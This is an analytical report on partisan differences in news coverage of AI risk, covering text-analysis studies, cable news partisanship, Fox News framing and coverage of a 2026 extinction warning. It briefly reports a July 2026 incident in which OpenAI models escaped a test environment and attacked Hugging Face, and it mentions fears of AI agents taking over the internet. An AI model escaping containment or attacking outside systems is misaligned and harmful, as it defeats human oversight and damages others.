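An article's tone can be negative while its foresight is positive, or the reverse. An article about a bitter lawsuit against an AI company might be full of negative words and still end with hopes for better cancer treatment, while a warm profile of a scientist might include a prediction of disaster. Foresight is closer than tone to the subject of this report, because a warning about extinction is a prediction.

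However, hopeful and threatening words cancel out in the index. An article that describes AI as likely either to cure most diseases or to kill everyone might score 1 for hopeful words and 1 for threatening ones. Its foresight score would then be 0, the same as that of an article with average amounts of both. If outlets published more warnings of extinction and more promises of abundance at the same time, the index might not change.

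Paluch preregistered the study, publicly recording the hypotheses and statistical methods before running the main analysis. This makes it harder to try many methods and report only the most striking result, but the protection is weaker than usual here because a pilot study had already analysed the same collection of articles. The thesis gives no results for a third planned measure, anticipation words minus fear words, which is unfortunate because fear is the emotion most relevant to catastrophic risk.

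The missing measure would have been imprecise anyway, because a general list of fear words cannot separate fear of AI from fear of crime or war in the same article. Paluch cites Hogenraad's work for the dictionary. Hogenraad's *Fear in the West* compiled 1,483 words that members of the public associated with fear and used them to study speeches by European leaders.

All word counting has this weakness to some degree. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of "mad", which can express anger or, in "he's mad for her", joy. The program relies on the other words in a text to outweigh such mistakes, so it works better on longer texts. Hunter and Grant checked its coding by hand in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective for the analysis of large online datasets*, and found that precision fell to 49.6% and recall to 41.7% for some categories. They used a small sample of online posts by eight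 people, so LIWC may do better on news articles. Errors would distort a comparison of left and right most if they were more common on one side, or became more common on one side over time.

### Seven-year trends by political leaning

Paluch expected tone to become more positive, but it fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.039. Over seven years that adds up to about 0.22 standard deviations, a change readers would hardly notice. If the scores followed a bell curve, an article with average tone at the start of 2018 would have been more positive than about 59% of the articles published at the end of 2024.

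The decline was similar in all three groups. Tone in left-leaning outlets fell about 0.008 standard deviations a year faster than in right-leaning ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.429). An overall test also found no significant difference among the three trends, although its reported figures contain an error. The thesis reports a chi-square of 0.69 with two degrees of freedom and a p-value of .950, but that chi-square gives a p-value of about .71. Both p-values are far above the usual threshold of .05, so the error does not change the conclusion.

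The trends may still have differed, even though the test found no difference. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.019 standard deviations a year on the difference between left and right. Tone could have fallen up to 0.026 standard deviations a year faster in left-leaning outlets than in right-leaning ones, or up to 0.011 a year faster in right-leaning ones. At the larger rate, the gap would have changed by about 0.18 standard deviations in seven years, nearly as much as tone itself fell.

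Foresight rose by 0.026 standard deviations a year, so the balance of future language became more hopeful even as overall tone darkened. It rose faster in centrist outlets, by 0.069 a year compared with left-leaning outlets and 0.063 compared with right-leaning ones. If the overall trend is roughly an average weighted by the number of articles, foresight rose by about 0.08 a year in centrist outlets and about 0.01 in each of the other two groups. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.608).

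Paluch suggests that centrist outlets came to write about AI as a normal source of economic opportunity, while politics shaped how the other outlets imagined the future. But a single centrist outlet whose coverage turned hopeful could also account for much of the rise, because the 14 outlets are split into three groups, with fewer than five per group on average. The statistical model gives each outlet its own average score but assumes that all outlets in a group follow the same trend. This assumption makes differences between the groups look more certain than they are, so the margin of error for tone is probably too narrow.

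### The month after ChatGPT's release

Paluch also looked for sudden changes around the releases of three OpenAI systems: GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. For each release, the model fitted one straight line to tone in the 30 days before and another to tone in the 30 days after. The result is the later line's slope minus the earlier line's, in standard deviations per day. The last column below multiplies this difference by 30 to show how far tone would have shifted from the earlier trend after 30 days, excluding any jump on the day of release.

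| Outlets, ChatGPT release | Change in slope per day | 95% interval | Effect after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +0.018 | 0.004 to 0.033 | +0.54 |
| Centre | +0.010 | 0.000 to 0.020 | +0.30 |
| Right | −0.034 | −0.045 to −0.022 | −1.02 |

A positive figure shows a change in slope, so it could mean that tone was rising after the release or only that it had stopped falling. But the difference between left and right, 0.052 a day, is statistically significant in Paluch's analysis. Foresight showed no reliable change after any of the releases.

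If the tone result is real, it may mean that liberal and conservative outlets converged. In Yi and colleagues' 2019 to 2021 sample, liberal-leaning outlets were more negative in tone. If that was still true in late 2022, a shift toward more positive coverage on the left and more negative coverage on the right would have brought the two sides closer together.

One good reason to doubt the result is its size. By the end of the month, tone in right-leaning outlets would have been one standard deviation below its earlier course, more than four times the decline in the whole sample over seven years. The estimate for centrist outlets around GPT-1 is even stranger. A change of −0.258 a day amounts to 7.7 standard deviations after 30 days, although Paluch had removed every article more than 3 standard deviations from the average. Slopes that steep usually come from very few articles. The full sample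 averages about 176 articles a month, only about 42 of them from centrist outlets, and there were probably fewer in 2018.

The standard errors, which indicate how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, are also puzzling. For all outlets together, the change in slope after ChatGPT was −0.015 a day with a standard error of 0.014, so it could easily be chance. Smaller samples normally give larger standard errors, but those for the left, centre and right separately are only about 0.007, 0.005 and 0.006, even though each group has far fewer articles. If the standard errors had grown in the usual way, and the mix of outlets was the same as in the full sample, the difference of 0.052 between left and right would have a standard error of about 0.033 and would no longer be statistically significant.

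The thesis is also inconsistent about the right. Its results section reports a significant fall after ChatGPT, but its discussion says that right-leaning outlets showed no significant change. The discussion may be referring to another test, which compared ChatGPT with the two earlier releases. In right-leaning outlets, the change in slope after ChatGPT was almost the same as after GPT-1 and GPT-3 combined, while in left-leaning outlets it was higher by 0.061 a day. Right-leaning coverage therefore changed after ChatGPT much as it had after two systems that few people outside the field had heard of, which makes it less likely that these outlets were reacting to the releases at all.

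News unrelated to AI may have caused some of these changes. Tone fell significantly across the whole sample after only one release, that of GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. George Floyd had been murdered three days earlier, and Yi and colleagues had already linked his murder to a more negative tone in AI coverage. Paluch's slopes fell by nearly the same amount on the left and the right in that window, as they might if both sides were reporting the same grim events. The ChatGPT window has a similar problem because its first half included the US midterm elections on 8 November 2022.

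### Why a split in 2023 could have gone unnoticed

The study period after ChatGPT's release ended on 30 December 2022, nearly three months before the pause letter and five months before the extinction statement. Most stories about ChatGPT that December could only report what the chatbot did and who was using it.

The long-term trends include 2023 and 2024, but each is a single straight line fitted to seven years, which can hide a sudden change in direction. In this invented example, the gap in tone between two groups of outlets shrinks until 2022 and then widens quickly.

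| Invented example | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in tone (standard deviations) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

If each year had the same number of articles, the best-fitting straight line through these figures would be flat, so a test like Paluch's would show no difference between the two groups' trends, even though the gap grew sixfold in two years.

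The trend line could also miss a small, sudden split. Suppose a gap of 0.1 standard deviations opened on 30 May 2023 and lasted to the end of 2024. If articles were spread evenly over the seven years, this would add about 0.015 standard deviations a year to the difference between the two trends, which is less than the margin of error of 0.019. The analysis could therefore have missed a lasting change almost half as large as the entire seven-year decline in tone.

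Paluch's sample also makes a split harder to find because it leaves out opinion pieces. This allows a cleaner comparison of news reporting, but columnists have more freedom than reporters to mock a warning of extinction or blame it on political opponents, and the sample would not show a split that appeared mainly in their writing. In the study by Allaham and colleagues, by contrast, most of the Right group came from commentary sites.

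The search phrase may have affected the results more over time, because by 2023 a reporter could write about "ChatGPT" or "generative AI" without using the words "artificial intelligence". Paluch acknowledges that the search may have missed some of this coverage and did not test other terms. If outlets on one political side adopted the new terms sooner, the sample would represent their coverage less well.

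### A test with separate trends before and after May 2023

Paluch has made the data and scripts public, so other researchers could look directly for a break in 2023. They would fit the following model to the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, where *t* is the date, *T* is 30 May 2023, and *After* is 0 before *T* and 1 from then on.

*tone = a + b·t + c·After + d·After·(t − T)*

Here *b* is the trend before the extinction statement, *c* is any sudden jump at the statement, and *d* is the change in trend afterwards. A reliable difference between left and right in *c* or *d* would be evidence of a political break. The researchers would also need to know each side's tone just before the statement, because a fall on the right would widen the gap only if the right was already more negative than the left or fell far enough to become so.

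The data cover about 19 months after the statement. At the sample's average rate, that period would include roughly 1,600 right-leaning and 900 left-leaning articles, and probably more, since AI coverage grew. That would be enough for a reasonable test of tone, although the small number of outlets would still limit it. The model should include a separate trend for each outlet, and the result should hold when any single outlet is removed.

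The researchers should also choose the date in advance, because anyone who tries enough dates will find a break. Repeating the analysis with dates when nothing notable happened, such as 30 May 2021, would show how often the method finds breaks by chance. Running the analysis on the fear words would supply the result missing from the thesis.

Even a clear break in tone would not establish its cause. Right-leaning outlets might have become more negative because they took extinction seriously, or because they were angry about "woke" chatbots. To tell which, researchers would need the text of the articles so they could compare those that mention extinction with the rest. They could also use it to check whether the higher share of existential risk in right-rated outlets' harm stories predates 2023.

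### Conservative and progressive newspapers in South Korea

In the months after ChatGPT's release, coverage of AI in two of South Korea's most prominent newspapers differed clearly along political lines. Chang (2024), in *Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?*, compared the conservative Chosun Ilbo with the progressive Hankyoreh. Chang collected 684 articles published between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2023 and analysed 584 after removing those with little to do with AI, according to Dolan (2025) in *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*.

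Two people coded each article by its frame instead of counting emotional words. Articles with a "development" frame presented AI as a source of economic growth, technical progress or a better life. Those with a "crisis" frame stressed risks, ethical problems and harmful effects. Chosun Ilbo mostly used the development frame, with articles about productivity, new business models, healthcare and education. Hankyoreh was more likely to use the crisis frame. It wrote about privacy, lost jobs, fake news and growing dependence on AI, and called for regulation. Dolan gives no percentages for either newspaper, so the size of the difference is unclear.

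The pattern resembles the political split that the Oxford researchers found in British coverage in 2018. Chang compares two national daily newspapers, which avoids the mix of tabloids, business titles and quality papers that complicates the American research.

But her sample begins on the day of ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show whether the difference in tone between the two newspapers had grown. Chosun Ilbo may already have been just as much more optimistic than Hankyoreh in 2021. The contrast could also come from the habits of a single newsroom, since the sample has only one newspaper on each side. Adding other newspapers would help, and *Framing the Pandemic*, a study of South Korean coverage of Covid-19, lists JoongAng Ilbo and DongA Ilbo as generally conservative and Kyunghyang Shinmun as progressive.

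The period Chang studied includes the pause letter, the extinction statement and the month after it. But nearly all the concerns Dolan lists for Hankyoreh are present or near-term, and extinction is not among them. A story about the extinction statement would presumably have counted as "crisis", along with stories about fake news and privacy. Dividing the "crisis" frame by type of danger would show whether the progressive Hankyoreh also gave more space to extinction, or whether Chosun Ilbo, despite its optimism about the economy, reported the warnings just as often.

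## Cable news, business channels and Fox News's account of AI risk

The American studies described so far used written articles, so they would not have detected a split over AI among American television channels. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) notes that 64% of US adults said in 2025 that they got news from television sometimes or often. Television audiences are also more divided by politics than those of news websites.

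Few studies examine television coverage of AI. Researchers have counted how often channels mentioned ChatGPT, and a study has examined how Fox News presents AI risk, but apparently no one has counted stories about extinction by channel.

### Mentions of ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism examined the first six months of ChatGPT coverage for Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Its television figures came from the Internet TV News Archive through the GDELT Project, which also runs the online news database that Allaham and colleagues searched. Searches of the archive use broadcast captions, so they measure how often people said a word on air, regardless of the point they were making.

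Business channels covered ChatGPT more than cable news channels did, and CNBC covered it most. Among the three big cable news channels, CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC, which was renamed MS NOW in November 2025. Television stations began running nearly daily stories about chatbots in early 2023, when Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine and Google announced Bard.

CNBC also had the most mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT in The GDELT Project's short note *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels*. Its morning stock market programme, Squawk on the Street, alone accounted for 11.6% of all mentions across six channels, so CNBC's lead is probably due in large part to investors' interest in the companies that make and sell AI.

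These figures count mentions of ChatGPT and its maker, so they cannot be used to rank the channels by how much they cover extinction. They would include a report on Microsoft's share price that mentioned ChatGPT but leave out an interview with Geoffrey Hinton about the end of humanity that didn't. Columbia Journalism Review observes that some television and online coverage resembled science fiction and went as far as "the destruction of humanity", but it does not name the channels.

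CNN and Fox News both looked at what generative AI might do to education and jobs. Fox also discussed political bias, and one of its hosts called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon". Allaham and colleagues found similar complaints on right-rated websites. Fox often mentioned Elon Musk, who had said ChatGPT was in danger of becoming "woke" and later supported the six-month pause, so mentioning him could introduce either a complaint about bias or a warning about dangerous AI.

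The ranking may not have lasted. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (April 2024) reported that the company had largely disappeared from television coverage. The Tow Center's six-month study period also ended at about the time of the extinction statement. Researchers could search the same archive for words such as "extinction" near "artificial intelligence", then divide the number of matches by each channel's total AI coverage. Repeating this for each month, starting before ChatGPT's release, would directly test whether the channels diverged.

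### How partisan the channels are in general

Dutta and her co-authors have produced the most detailed recent measure of partisanship on American television. They analysed 408,464 news episodes that aired between January 2013 and March 2025 on Fox News, MSNBC, CNN and the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored a sample of segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The researchers trained a smaller program on those scores, used it to score all 3.5 million segments, and averaged the results for each episode.

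They also labelled segments for eight features of partisan language, six of which concern the parties: negativity towards Democrats or Republicans, support for either side's views, and blame for either side. The other two are inflammatory language and a focus on facts. Together the eight features explain 73% of the variation in the scores. With each feature set to 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, the equation is roughly:

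*score = 50.4 + 17.1 (supports Republican views) − 10.4 (supports Democratic views) + 8.6 (negative about Democrats) − 8.2 (negative about Republicans) + 6.8 (blames Democrats) − 9.1 (blames Republicans) + 1.2 (inflammatory)*

The focus on facts has almost no effect on the score, so these examples omit it. In one invented segment about AI, a host praises a Republican plan to beat China, criticises Democrats and blames them for delays. Its predicted partisanship score is about 83. In another, a scientist warns in inflammatory terms that AI will kill everyone and mentions neither party. Its predicted score is about 52, close to neutral. A channel could broadcast the second kind of segment every night without appearing partisan, so a partisanship score does not show how seriously a channel takes the risk of extinction.

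| Share of segments, 2013 to 2025 | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support their own side's views | 69.8% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| Negative about the other side | 61.6% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Inflammatory language | 33.6% | 18.1% | 10.5% |
| Focus on facts | 16.6% | 32.9% | 49.4% |

"Their own side" means Republicans for Fox News and Democrats for CNN and MSNBC. Fox was the most partisan of the three on every topic in the study, and over 90% of its episodes leaned conservative. About 55% of MSNBC's episodes and 30% of CNN's leaned liberal. The broadcast networks stayed close to neutral.

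MSNBC's average score fell from 46.1 in 2013–2016 to 34.3 in 2017–2020 and CNN's fell from 50.2 to 42.0, while Fox's rose from 68.6 to 74.9. MSNBC and CNN became less partisan after Joe Biden's election, but Fox's conservative alignment grew after each election, whichever party won. To check whether political bias in GPT-4o had produced these results, the researchers repeated the analysis on a sample with four other language models, including xAI's Grok, and got the same main findings.

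The study does not track AI separately. Its 12 topic categories include climate change, immigration and foreign policy, but a story about AI could fall under foreign policy, the economy, the presidential administration or "other topics". Researchers could still use the data to test whether the channels diverged on AI if they picked out the segments that mention it. Biden was president from January 2021 to January 2025, so they could compare coverage before and after May 2023 without a change of president. After January 2025, a shift on CNN or MSNBC might only be a reaction to Donald Trump's return.

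Business channels also differ in their politics. University of Colorado Boulder's *'Selling anger'* (2025) describes a working paper that used captions from 2012 to 2024 to find the public figures each channel named, then scored the tone of the 150 words around each name. Fox Business, like Fox News, covered Democrats more often and more negatively than Republicans. CNBC and Bloomberg were more balanced and less political. An AI story on Fox Business may therefore resemble one on Fox News more than one on CNBC.

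### China, the left and the individual

Sakina Hansen's *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (2026) is the study closest to the subject of catastrophic AI risk on television news brands. It examined how Fox News had presented the risks of AI since ChatGPT's release, using what Hansen calls a "bespoke" discourse analysis, a form of close reading designed for the study. The abstract does not specify the sample size, the closing date, or whether the material came from the channel, the website or both.

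That last detail matters because Fox's programmes vary a good deal. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the evening talk show Hannity averaged 84.6 and the news programme Special Report 68.1. A sample drawn mostly from talk shows would probably contain more attacks on the left than one drawn from news reports.

Hansen found that Fox presented AI risk mainly as a Chinese threat to the nation, as ideological overreach by "the Left", or as the individual's responsibility. The framing of AI risk as overreach by the Left fits the complaint about "woke AI" in the paper's title. A hypothetical example of the individual-responsibility framing is a report on voice-cloning fraud in which the presenter tells viewers to set a family password but doesn't discuss what the company selling the software should do.

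Hansen argues that each way of describing the risk affects which government responses seem legitimate. If the danger is China, the obvious response is to build AI faster or restrict what China can buy. If the danger is the left, regulation looks like part of the problem. And if people are responsible for protecting themselves, regulators have less to do.

Recent clips show the first two patterns, sometimes in the same segment. Berger collected examples from Fox News and Fox Business between February and July 2026 in *Fox personalities blame "far-left activists" and China for driving data center opposition*. The Fox Business host Stuart Varney said the left wanted to "call a halt to AI development" and described this as an attack on American success. On Fox News, the anchor Dana Perino introduced a report on "far-left activists" who opposed data centres, and cited reports alleging that some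 of the groups had ties to Chinese financing.

Some of these claims were wrong. Fox apologised on air after the investor Kevin O'Leary, a guest on its programmes, claimed that China was funding several opponents of his planned data centre in Utah. Fox said it knew of no evidence for this. A Fox poll in June had found that 57% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats would oppose a data centre in their area.

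Berger published the collection with Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media and looks for clips of this kind. The clips confirm that Fox broadcast such arguments, but they can't show how common the arguments were. The clips are also about data centres, which people oppose because of noise, water use and electricity bills as well as fear of AI.

### The "red-techno scare" and extinction

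Hansen calls the three patterns together a "red-techno scare", a contemporary form of anti-communism. The name recalls the Red Scares that followed the two world wars, when many American politicians and newspapers warned of communists abroad and their supposed helpers at home. In Hansen's account, China is now the foreign enemy, the American left is the enemy within, and AI is the technology through which they threaten the country. The emphasis on individual responsibility fits with anti-communism because it favours private solutions over collective ones.

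The comparison is most convincing for segments that link the two enemies, as Perino's did, and less convincing for stories about China alone. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so worry about Chinese AI was not limited to conservatives or to people who feared communism. Hansen also describes the pattern as an attempt to "reconstruct capitalism", but a close reading of broadcasts or articles cannot establish why Fox's editors chose them.

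A warning about extinction could fit two of the three patterns, though extinction is not itself one of them. It fits the Chinese threat if the fear is that China will build an uncontrollable system first. The conservative host Glenn Beck made an argument of this kind on his own programme in June 2026, according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, when he asked opponents of data centres how they would feel about their grandchildren living "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China". Beck used this warning about permanent loss of control as a reason to build more AI, whereas the signatories of the pause letter used a similar fear as a reason to stop.

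Hosts can also turn a warning about extinction into a story about the left. If a politician such as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders cites the danger to justify regulation, a host can discuss the politician's motives without asking whether the danger is real. In one of Berger's examples, the commentator Gordon Chang criticised Sanders on Fox Business for hosting a panel on international cooperation over AI safety that included two Chinese scientists.

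Individual responsibility is a poor fit for extinction, because viewers can take precautions against a fraudulent phone call but not against the end of humanity. If Fox covered extinction often, researchers would probably need a fourth category for stories in which a scientist or company head gives the warning and nobody blames China or the left. Hansen claims that Fox represented AI risk *primarily* in the three ways, which leaves room for such stories.

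### What the Fox study needs for comparison

A study of one channel cannot show that the channel is unusual. CNN and MSNBC may also have presented AI as a contest with China, and their reports on AI fraud may also have ended with advice to viewers. Only the attacks on the left are unlikely to have been equally common on all three channels. Even those attacks may have little to do with AI, because well over half of Fox's segments across all subjects were negative about Democrats. Comparing Fox's AI coverage with its coverage of technologies such as vaccines or electric cars would show whether AI attracted more of these attacks than other technologies did.

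The study also does not show a change over time, because it begins with ChatGPT's release. Fox might have described AI as a Chinese threat just as often before then. Right-leaning British outlets were already emphasising geopolitics in their AI coverage in 2018.

No comparable study of CNN's or MSNBC's coverage of AI risk seems to exist. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026) covers 44 website stories, 19 of them from CNN, but they are about the use of AI in journalism. The rest come from Al Jazeera English and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, so the study does not allow a comparison with a conservative American outlet.

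*American Paranoia* (Choi and Babcock, 2024) compared Fox News with The New York Times, a left-leaning newspaper. Choi and Babcock gave ChatGPT a selection of articles from both outlets, asked it what each author was afraid of, and then asked for the keywords that recurred in its answers. Those keywords included "existential threat", "discrimination" and "surveillance". Choi and Babcock concluded that writers at both outlets described AI in the same "paranoid" style, which they traced to a long tradition in American culture.

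Their exercise usefully challenges the idea that Fox's fears are distinctive, but it cannot settle whether they are. Their question to ChatGPT assumed that every author was afraid of something. They also drew the keywords from the combined answers for both outlets, so "existential threat" could have come mostly from one of them.

### Tone and the party in power

A short comparison on AllSides' website suggests that the channels' attitudes to AI policy depend on who is president. In December 2025, Carroll (2025), then a master's student in public policy, compared a handful of CNN and Fox News articles about Biden's executive orders on AI with others about Trump's in *Media Bias Alert*.

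Carroll thinks that Biden and Trump both feared losing control of a powerful technology, and that coverage by Fox and CNN made their AI orders look further apart than they were. Fox warned in one headline that Biden's order "could centralize control over tech". Under Trump, it ran the headline "Trump declares US will win global AI race". CNN's report on Biden's order opened by describing it in much the same terms as the White House did. After Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy politically biased AI, CNN asked "Are AI models 'woke'? The answer isn't so simple" and, by Carroll's account, quoted only critics.

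The examples are too few to show a pattern, and one is a poor match. Carroll quotes a Fox headline from February 2023 as criticism of Biden's AI order, but Biden did not sign that order until 30 October 2023, so the headline must concern an earlier one. Biden's AI order also dealt with a wide range of AI risks, while the Trump order that CNN examined was about political bias in software the government buys. A reporter with no preference between the presidents might still have covered the two orders differently.

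Carroll's argument is compatible with the finding by Dutta and colleagues that Fox moved to the right whichever party held the presidency. Dutta and colleagues measured Fox's partisanship, while Carroll's argument is about its attitude to government action on AI. An article attacking a Democratic president's AI order and one praising a Republican's would both get a conservative score, so Fox's partisanship could stay high while its attitude to government action on AI reversed.

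A fairer comparison would be between Fox's coverage of Biden's executive order and its coverage of Trump's order of 2 June 2026. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results, while Trump's asked companies to give the government early access to new models so that officials could check them for cybersecurity risks. If Fox described Biden's requirement as government control and Trump's request as sensible protection, the party in power would be a likely explanation, though the coverage might also differ because only Biden's measure was compulsory.

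Even a clear finding about Fox would not apply to conservative media as a whole. Media Matters collected statements from right-wing hosts in spring 2026 and found the hosts divided on AI. Megyn Kelly, a former Fox host with her own podcast, said people were not talking enough about the "existential threat" from AI. On Fox News, Greg Gutfeld said AI would create as many jobs as it destroyed, but the Fox contributor Mollie Hemingway sympathised with graduates who had booed speakers for praising AI.

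## Mainstream and conservative outlets during the warnings of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Howard Kurtz, who covers the media for Fox News, mocked The New York Times's alarm over AI in a column but ended by sharing it. Both reactions appeared again in conservative outlets in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Some of these outlets reported the warning without mockery. Others called it a ploy to bring in regulation, and The Daily Wire did so while arguing that the danger deserved serious attention. Because these stories were selected, they show which positions existed but not how common they were, and none comes from a tabloid.

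### Howard Kurtz's column of October 2025

Kurtz began with "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", a New York Times column by Stephen Witt. Witt had spoken to Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian computer scientist, who had trouble sleeping because he feared an AI would engineer a virus to eliminate humanity. Kurtz acknowledged that Witt balanced this with the hopeful view of Meta's AI chief, but expected readers to remember the man who couldn't sleep.

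Kurtz was less fair to The Washington Post, which he accused of joining the "apocalyptic rhetoric race". In the Post essay, the University of Chicago professor Eric Oliver wrote that some industry leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but he also called the data behind such estimates mysterious. Kurtz quoted that doubt but then ignored it, joking that people still had a 3 in 4 chance of living out their lives.

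Kurtz then turned serious. He found AI videos of dead celebrities unnerving and thought it strange that scientists couldn't control something they had created. He concluded that AI was a Frankenstein that was "starting to act like a monster". He joked mostly about the newspapers' wording, not the danger. He blamed neither China nor the left, so the column does not follow the anti-communist pattern Hansen found in Fox's account of AI risk.

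### From Coxon's resignation to Trump's "hoax" posts

The warnings of September 2026 followed a cyberattack in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. At the time, Trump told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). He added that the United States must not fall behind China.

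On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News, he was worried about unsafe practices and about people underestimating AI's capabilities. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

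Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Stanciuc (2026) reported the reply in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* for The Next Web, a technology site. The Daily Wire, without naming Hubinger, quoted what is evidently the same reply, in which he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% but described the risk from present models as low.

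Next, on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), another Associated Press report. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that a slower pace would be worth the drawbacks. A Washington Post story excerpted in AllSides' *Trump wants to push tempo of AI race* (2026) reported that the leaders of three major companies wanted a pact to slow their competition and were privately discussing a new safety body.

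Trump first answered during a visit to Ireland, where he said that "very negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. AllSides' *Trump downplays warnings of AI risks, citing rivalry with China* (2026) carries the opening of the BBC's story on these remarks. On Monday 14 September he went further in a series of social media posts, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and saying that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

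Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and climate change, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026), in the Axios article *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes this as turning a complex debate into a partisan one. Less than seven weeks earlier, Trump had been talking about controls, so any outlet that took its position from him had to change it between July and September.

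### How outlets reported the resignation

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the year's most widely discussed extinction warning, under a headline that mentioned Coxon's "out-of-control" AI fears. Yi and colleagues had classified the Journal as conservative-leaning in their study of 2019 to 2021.

Some outlets were more careful than others about whose belief they were reporting. Coxon's post was about what people in the industry believed, and the progressive site Common Dreams made that clear in its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). The headline on AllSides' own round-up attributed the claim that AI could kill everyone to Coxon himself. The difference is small, because the BBC quoted a former Anthropic researcher who personally saw a strong chance of everyone dying soon if development continued at its current pace.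 Still, Common Dreams, which is openly partisan, was at least as precise as AllSides, which exists to balance partisan news.

Common Dreams showed its politics by presenting the warning partly as evidence against big companies. It filed the story under "corporate power", and its summary quoted Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan who called for a pause in AI development.

The PBS News Hour introduced the story by reading out much of Coxon's post, according to a transcript from the Oregon broadcaster OPB. The passage included both his warning and his statement that it was "not a marketing stunt".

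Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News's Special Report on 9 September. The programme's post about the interview, which The Daily Wire reproduced, was headed "ULTIMATE SUPER WEAPON" and quoted Coxon as calling AI possibly the most dangerous technology humanity had created. Coxon also told Baier that countries had no choice but to cooperate. The interview gave his warning a large audience, and Baier also tested his motives, as a news interviewer would with any whistleblower, by asking whether he had coordinated his resignation with anyone else. Coxon said no.

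Coxon also appeared on Anderson Cooper's programme on CNN. The programme's post quoted him as saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives" and racing to build "a deadly technology". Fox and CNN are far apart on Dutta and colleagues' partisanship scale, but they promoted their interviews in much the same way. But Special Report is one of Fox's less partisan programmes, so its interview is weak evidence of how the channel's evening talk shows treated the subject.

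Other Fox programmes and stations also relayed the warning. In Fox News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher warns AI could become a 'super weapon'*, a clip from the daytime show Outnumbered, a panel discussed the possibility of AI escaping human control. FOX 10 Phoenix's *AI extinction warning issued by former Anthropic researcher*, a video from a local station, called the warning "stark" and said that unchecked AI development could lead to human extinction. Neither video's description mocks the warning.

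### Network news and newspapers after Trump's posts

By 14 September the story was also about the president. Hours after that evening's broadcasts, the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters published Bonilla (2026), *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*. Bonilla called AI the three networks' "consensus top story" but objected to the tone of the coverage rather than the amount, accusing ABC and NBC of "echoing hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" and praising CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves.

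Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a column published on 19 September, made a similar complaint and quoted the networks at more length. On NBC's Today, Savannah Guthrie opened with "Doomsday warning!" and said the leading AI developers believed humanity was at risk. Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic, said people should be "extremely worried". On ABC's World News Tonight, David Muir began by reporting that Trump had rejected "new and dire warnings" even as three top AI rivals agreed it was time to slow down.

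Fox chose these lines as examples of panic, so they are probably among the most dramatic of the week, but they were mostly accurate. Trump had rejected the warnings, and the companies' leaders had called for a slowdown. Guthrie's version goes further than the passage of Amodei's essay that the Associated Press quoted, which was about AI agents taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But Amodei and Altman had both signed the extinction statement in 2023, so she did not invent the fear.

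Muir seems to have misattributed one figure. Fox quoted him attributing the estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction to a former AI researcher, but the estimate in the reply to Coxon came from someone who still worked at Anthropic, which would have been more striking to report. Muir's introduction, as quoted, also left out Hubinger's view that present models posed little risk.

Newspapers and websites chose different angles on the same posts by Trump. The left-leaning Salon's *"Hoax": Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) presented the president as at odds with both parties. The Daily Wire, writing about the reaction to Coxon, said that nearly the whole Democratic Party had seized on his warning. By a count that The Daily Wire repeated, 22 governors and members of Congress had responded to Coxon with calls to regulate AI, and three of them were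 Republicans, which gives some support to both accounts.

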